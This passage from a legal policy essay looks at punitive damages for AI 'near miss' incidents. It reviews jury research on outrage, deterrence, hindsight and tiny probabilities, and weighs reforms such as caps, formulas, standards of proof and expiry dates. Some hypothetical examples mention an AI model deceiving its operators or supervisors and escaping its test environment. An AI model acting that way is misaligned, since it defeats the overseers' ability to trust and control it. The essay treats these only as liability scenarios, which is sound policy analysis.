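Weil's hope that juries' mistakes will cancel out may be enough for deterrence, but it isn't much of an answer to a complaint about fairness. A company might face an award like this only once, and if the jury sets it too high, the company won't have a low award to offset it.

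### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If the possible loss is large enough, almost any award can be justified. At $13 million each, the lives of eight billion people come to about $104 quadrillion, so a one in a billion chance of human extinction is an expected harm of $104 million. That is slightly more than the expected harm in our example, and would support punitive damages of about $520 million for the same incident. An expert who testified that the chance was one in a million would raise the award to $520 billion, and the jury would have no way to test either estimate. A plaintiff could use this reasoning against a company that sells a spreadsheet assistant, since nobody can prove that the assistant's chance of contributing to extinction is less than one in a billion.

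Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, an unarmed mugger promises Pascal an enormous reward in return for his wallet. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the mugger can always promise a reward large enough to make the gamble worthwhile.

One reply is to ignore chances below some floor. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, because that was roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, and such men didn't worry about it. American regulators often treat a 1 in a million lifetime risk of cancer as negligible. But Buffon's floor would excuse our developer, and any floor gives companies a reason to divide their risks. A developer could release ten slightly different versions of a model, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The law could add up the risks of related releases,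 but then courts would have to decide which ones are related.

Another reply is to cap the loss. If courts valued no catastrophe at more than $1 trillion, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe would add at most $1,000 to the expected harm. But courts would then be treating the death of everyone as no worse than the death of 77,000 people.

A model with a tiny chance of causing extinction might also have a one in a billion chance of preventing it, perhaps by helping someone stop a pandemic. A court that counts only the bad possibilities will always calculate a large expected harm.

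Courts need not ignore chances just because they are small. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of damage to a reactor's core as a safety benchmark, and engineers can support such a figure with records of how often pumps and valves fail. The one in a billion estimate has no comparable support. So requiring evidence for an estimate seems better than setting a minimum probability.

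### Do jurors agree about punishment?

Someone still has to turn even a good estimate into an award. In *Assessing Punitive Damages* (1997), Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade studied how ordinary people do this, and they reported the statistics more fully in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998). They recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and gave each ten short cases in which a customer had sued a company over an injury. In every case, the company already owed $200,000 in compensation. Some participants rated how outrageous the company's behavior was on a scale from 0 to 6. Others rated how severely they would punish the company on the same scale, and the rest named a sum in punitive damages.

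Men and women, rich and poor, and black, white and Hispanic participants ranked the cases for punishment in almost the same order. The researchers then drew random groups of 12 and treated the middle answer in each group as a jury's verdict. The correlation between one set of these simulated juries and another was 0.87 for outrage and 0.89 for punishment, but only 0.42 for dollar awards (1 would be perfect agreement). One case concerned a child who had swallowed allergy pills from a bottle with a false "childproof" label. When the child was badly hurt and the company was large, the middle award was $2 million, but 95 percent of the simulated juries' awards fell between $500,000 and $15 million.

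Sunstein and colleagues think jurors' awards vary because the dollar scale has no upper end and no reference point. Two people asked to rate the brightness of a light with any number they like may answer 10 and 200, though they see the same light. Similarly, two jurors who are equally angry may write down $1 million and $10 million.

These simulated juries never deliberated, and deliberation seems to make matters worse. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) describes a later experiment in which about 3,000 people deliberated in groups of six. In 27 percent of the cases, the group's award matched or exceeded the highest sum any member had favored beforehand. One group, whose members had initially favored between $200,000 and $10 million, awarded $50 million.

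Exxon paid for the 1997 study while it was appealing the $5 billion award over the *Exxon Valdez* spill. The researchers said that Exxon had no responsibility for their conclusions. When the Supreme Court decided that appeal in 2008, it declined to rely on this line of research because of the funding. The funding is a reason to check the work carefully. But the basic finding, that people agree more on a 0 to 6 scale than in dollars, fits what psychologists had already found about brightness and loudness.

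### Do people want optimal deterrence?

Preventive awards also require jurors to think about deterrence, which doesn't seem to come naturally. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (1999), in *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?*, gave 699 people in Phoenix three injury cases, again with $200,000 in compensation. They told each participant that companies have to pay in such situations either one time in 100, one in 10 or one in 5. By Polinsky and Shavell's formula, the punitive damages should have been $19.8 million, $1.8 million and $800,000. The average awards were about $890,000, $970,000 and $1.01 million. They rose slightly when they should have fallen, though the differences were not statistically significant.

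The participants may not have understood the argument, so the researchers also questioned 84 law students at the University of Chicago, who had studied the economics of deterrence in their first year. One question described a judge who canceled punitive damages against a reckless employer because the victim had been certain to sue, so the damages weren't needed to offset a chance of escaping liability. Another described a tax agency that raised its penalties in Utah because it had few agents there. About 84 percent of the students disagreed with the judge and 75 percent with the tax agency.

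Schkade and colleagues describe an earlier study by Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov that supports the same conclusion. Most people in it, including a group of judges, chose the same penalty whether it would lead a company to make a safer product or to stop making the product, leaving only less safe ones on the market. A jury that thinks like this might well punish an AI developer, but there is no particular reason to expect the sum to be close to $500 million or to change with the size of the danger.

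### Punishing companies that analyze their risks

Jurors may punish the analysis that a preventive award should encourage. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, gave car accident cases to almost 500 people who were eligible for jury service. They imposed punitive damages more often on a company that had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against its benefits, even if the analysis was sound. The award was also larger when the company had valued safety more highly in its analysis, because jurors took the company's figure as a starting point. A developer that valued each life at $13 million might therefore pay more than one that valued it at $3 million.

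Viscusi thinks real juries do the same, and cites a $4.8 billion award against General Motors in 1999 and a $250 million award against Chrysler. MacCoun replied in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that the result shouldn't surprise anyone who remembers the anger at Ford's calculations about the Pinto.

Another of Viscusi's experiments is closer to an AI catastrophe. In this experiment, described in Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (2003), an airline had declined to spend $2,000 on repairing a cargo door. The expected harm was always $1,500, so the airline was not negligent under the Hand formula. In one version, the danger was a 1 in 10 chance of losing $15,000 of property, and in another it was a one in a million chance of a $1.5 billion accident that killed 290 people. Overall, 84 percent of the mock jurors wanted to punish the airline. The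 figure was between 74 and 78 percent when the accident destroyed only property, and 95 or 96 percent when it killed people, whether 29 or 290.

Viscusi treats these answers as mistakes. Feigenson disagrees, arguing that jurors may reasonably think a company should spend somewhat more than the expected harm to avoid killing people, and that $2,000 isn't much more than $1,500. That seems right for the cargo door, but it doesn't remove the worry about AI. If jurors respond mostly to whether people might die, and hardly at all to how many or how likely that is, a plaintiff who can describe a deadly catastrophe has little need for a good estimate of either.

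Companies may respond by not writing things down. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, quotes a General Motors memo that told staff to avoid the terms "safety", "defect", "deathtrap" and "you're toast". In 2007, the company estimated that recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch would cost $100 million, but it didn't recall them until 2014. Using the government's value at the time of $9.1 million per life, Viscusi calculates that preventing even the 13 deaths General Motors acknowledged would have been worth $118 million. He suspects that fear of lawsuits helped produce this culture, but admits that nobody knows. The company may simply have wanted to hide the problem.

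### How predictable are real awards?

The best evidence on the other side comes from real trials. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues studied a year of verdicts from 45 large American counties and reported in 1997 that juries seldom awarded punitive damages, and that when they did, the sum was closely related to the compensation. In another study that Feigenson cites, of 74 counties between 1988 and 1990, punitive damages were awarded in only 8.3 percent of the cases that plaintiffs won.

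Both sides may be right about how predictable awards are. Eisenberg's group predicted the logarithm of the award, so an error by a factor of ten counts the same whether the award is small or large. Sunstein and colleagues accept that awards are fairly predictable on that scale, but reply that companies pay in dollars. An error that looks moderate in logarithms could be the difference between $500 million and $5 billion. But the experiment by Sunstein and colleagues fixed compensation at $200,000 in every case, which removed what seems to be the best predictor of real awards.

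This evidence is less reassuring for near misses than for ordinary cases. Real punitive awards are predictable largely because juries keep them fairly close to the compensation, whereas Weil would ask juries to award 25 or even 250 times as much. The real awards most like those he proposes are the very large ones. In 2004, Joni Hersch and Viscusi examined 63 punitive awards of $100 million or more and found that juries had made 95 percent of them and that their size was not significantly related to the compensation. The second finding is disputed, because Eisenberg and Martin Wells later analyzed awards of this size and did find a significant relation.

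How much anyone should conclude from mock trials is also open to question. In its full title, Vidmar's *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* accuses the book that collected these experiments of "overreaching". The participants read short summaries and heard no witnesses or lawyers. Real jurors spend much longer on a case but see only one, and participants who saw several found it easier to tell the bad cases from the very bad ones.

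### Anger at the machine

A jury in an AI case might be angry at the system as well as the company. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reviews research in which people readily blame AI systems for harm. In studies by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, participants wanted to punish an AI system but were mostly unwilling to let it own anything a court could take away. They also doubted that punishing it would work as retribution or deterrence. In an older experiment by Richard Ferdig and Punya Mishra, people gave up some of their own money to reduce the share of a computer that had divided a fund unfairly, though they later acknowledged that money meant nothing to the computer.

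Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap" if the law punishes a developer and the public still feels that the real culprit has escaped. This could raise damages, because the developer is the only defendant with money, or lower them, if jurors blame the AI system instead of the people who released it. In their review, Ungless and colleagues found very little research on what punishment the public wants, and none of the studies they describe had people set damages against an AI company. So we don't know which effect would be larger.

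### Hindsight

People tend to see an event as more predictable after it has happened. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and about a quarter said yes. They told others that the city had skipped the precaution and a flood had followed, and 57 percent of them thought the city had been negligent. Warning people about hindsight did little to reduce this effect.

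Hastie and Viscusi concluded from similar experiments that juries are poor at setting punitive damages. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, argued that their evidence did not justify changing the system. Judges and regulators also know the outcome, so hindsight is an argument against juries in particular only if someone else resists it better.

In a near-miss case, hindsight can make the award too high or too low. A jury that has just heard how a model deceived its operators may put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 when the developer's own evidence pointed to 1 in 10,000. That would raise the award to $5 billion. But if the jury also decides that the small incident was bound to happen, when it had only a 1 in 5 chance, the award falls to $1 billion.

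### Unpopular companies and favored ones

Officials who are free to choose an estimate can use it to target a company they dislike. They could call almost any embarrassing incident a near miss, because almost anything an AI system does wrong shows that its developer doesn't fully control it. Robinson warned that a judge who can choose among the purposes of punishment can justify whatever sentence she already wants. A judge who can also choose among imaginary catastrophes has even more freedom.

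American law offers some protection against arbitrary enforcement. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), San Francisco had refused laundry permits to about 200 Chinese applicants while granting nearly all the others, and the Supreme Court held that enforcing a seemingly fair law so unequally was unconstitutional. But since *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a defendant who claims selective prosecution has had to show that the government did not prosecute similar people. This would be hard for an AI company, because there are few frontier developers and a government lawyer can always find some difference between their models.

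Most state attorneys general are elected, and in Illinois only the attorney general can collect penalties under the new AI law. An attorney general might pursue a company because voters hate it, or spare one that employs many of them. Juries have local loyalties too. Sunstein and colleagues mention an experiment in which mock jurors awarded more when the plaintiff came from their own community.

Favoritism is harder to detect when the departure reduces liability. If a regulator waives a fine because a developer reported an incident promptly, nobody has much reason to sue over it, and a competitor may never learn that it would have been treated differently.

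### A published formula

A formula would mainly reduce the differences between juries' awards. Sunstein and colleagues suggest that jurors rate a case from 0 to 6 and that a court convert the rating into dollars, using a table based on a large survey. In their data, this typically cut the error by more than half, with error measured as the distance from what the whole population would have awarded. But the table's dollar figures would come from people who mostly ignore deterrence, so the awards would be more consistent but no better at preventing a catastrophe.

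Weil's formula is meant to give the right amount, but jurors would have to apply it. When Viscusi gave mock jurors the model instructions that Polinsky and Shavell had written, they were unwilling or unable to follow them, even though those instructions require only the chance of escaping liability. Publishing a formula also doesn't provide the numbers to put into it. *Pricing lives for corporate and governmental risk decisions* proposes that regulators use a standard value of life when they set sanctions. That would settle whether a death counts as $9 million or $13 million, but the amount depends much more on whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

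A legislature could instead attach fixed sums to facts that a court can check, such as whether a model escaped from its test environment or deceived the people supervising it. Nobody would have to estimate the danger in court, but legislators would have to estimate it when they chose the sums. Companies would also work hardest to avoid what was on the list.

### Advance notice

Notice does the most to prevent selective use. If a statute specifies in advance which incidents count as near misses, an attorney general can't invent a new category for a company she dislikes. Notice also limits hindsight, because legislators decide what is dangerous before they know which company will have the accident. Such a statute also satisfies Alexander's notice principle, at least if it gives some idea of how much a company could owe.

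A list leaves out dangers that nobody foresaw. Legislators could add a general clause covering any similar incident, but this would restore some of the discretion that the list removed. Advance notice also doesn't ensure that the penalty amounts are correct, since legislators could announce a ridiculous penalty years in advance.

### A fixed multiplier or a cap

Suppose the law capped punitive damages at nine times the compensation. The $5 billion and $500 million awards would both fall to $180 million, while the $50 million award would stay the same. A hundredfold error in the estimate would then change the award by a factor of less than four. With a fixed multiplier, the award would be the same however large the estimated danger.

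That makes awards predictable by ignoring real differences between models. If the chance of catastrophe was actually 1 in 1,000, the developer would expect to pay only $36 million in punitive damages for a $1 billion danger. A threshold of nine times the compensation is also as arbitrary as any other, though a company would at least know what it was.

Caps seem to control the size of awards. *The Punitive Damages Calculus* (McMichael and Viscusi, 2017) analyzed verdicts in state courts and found that caps made awards smaller but no less frequent. So a cap wouldn't stop juries from punishing the wrong company. It might even raise some awards if the jury knows about it. Robbennolt and Studebaker (1999) found that mock jurors awarded more when the cap was higher, presumably because the cap suggested what counts as a large award.

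### Proof of the risk

The most direct way to guard against unsupported estimates is to set a standard of proof. By 1997, more than half the American states had raised the standard of proof for punitive damages, usually to clear and convincing evidence. McMichael and Viscusi found that awards were more frequent and larger in states with lower standards, so the wording of the standard seems to matter in practice.

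A court could apply the same standard to the size of the danger. Suppose credible experts put the chance of catastrophe between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The plaintiff has clearly proved only that it was at least 1 in 100,000, so the award should be $50 million. A one in a billion chance of extinction would usually add nothing to the award, because the plaintiff couldn't prove even that small a chance. This standard also makes it harder to single out an unpopular company, since its unpopularity isn't evidence that its model is dangerous.

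But the standard would lead courts to charge too little whenever the danger is real but hard to prove, which may be the usual situation with a new technology. It would also reward a developer for not testing, unless the law required a developer that hadn't tested to prove that the danger was small. That would be harsh on a small company that couldn't afford the tests, though perhaps such a company shouldn't release a model that needs them.

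### Judges and experts

Judges seem to handle rare dangers somewhat better than jurors do. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that jurors made especially large errors when a loss was big and improbable, and that a sample of state judges made fewer errors. In the cargo door experiment, only about 30 percent of the judges would have awarded punitive damages, but 69 percent would have in the version with 290 deaths, which is the one most like an AI catastrophe. Studies of real trials disagree about whether judges award less than juries in comparable cases.

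Schkade and colleagues suggest giving the calculation to a regulatory agency, which could pursue deterrence even if the public doesn't. An agency could also compare cases with one another, which a single jury can't do. In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001) argue that people who judge cases one at a time produce a pattern they would reject if they saw it whole. Officials can produce such patterns too. At the time, the maximum fine for a serious violation of American worker-safety rules was $7,000, while harming a protected wild bird could cost $25,000.

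Experts would still disagree about the chance of a catastrophe. Taking the decision away from juries also has a moral drawback. Feigenson complains that Viscusi and his co-authors judge juries almost entirely by how well they deter and ignore retribution, which most people think is part of the purpose of punitive damages. Jurors in the Texas experiment largely agreed about how badly a company had behaved, which suggests that a jury could decide whether the developer was reckless and an agency could calculate the charge for the danger.

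### Appeals

Judges can reduce or overturn extreme awards, whatever produced them. In *Honda v. Oberg* (1994), the Supreme Court held that states must let judges review the size of punitive damages. This review often works. A trial judge cut the $4.8 billion award against General Motors to about $1.1 billion, and an appeals court threw out the $250 million award against Chrysler.

However, federal judges may reduce a jury's award but not increase it, which undermines Weil's hope that errors will cancel out. Suppose that half of all juries would award $50 million in our example and the other half $950 million, so that the average is the correct $500 million. If judges cut the high awards to $500 million but cannot raise the low ones, the average falls to $275 million. The developer would then expect to pay $55 million for a danger of $100 million. To keep the average right, either judges would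 need the power to raise awards, or juries would have to set them too high in the first place.

Appeals judges also need something to compare an award with, and there are no earlier awards for near misses. Appeals would be slow too. The Exxon case ended 19 years after the spill, and an AI developer might release dozens of new models in that time.

### Expiry dates

A legislature that acts in a panic after a disaster could make its law expire after, say, five years unless legislators vote to renew it. By then, people might be calmer and know more about the danger. Expiry would also remove any estimates in the law that were reasonable for the models of 2026 but no longer made sense for those of 2031.

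Temporary laws are often extended or made permanent. Congress meant the Price-Anderson Act to protect the nuclear industry for ten years, but has kept extending it. In 2001, Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Expiry dates might work better if renewal required a published report on which companies had paid, how much, and whether the estimates behind the awards had proved accurate.

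An expiry date can also weaken deterrence while the law is still in force. A developer that expects the law to lapse next year has less reason to worry about a model that might cause an incident in three years. To prevent this, the law could keep covering every model released before it expired, no matter when the incident happens.
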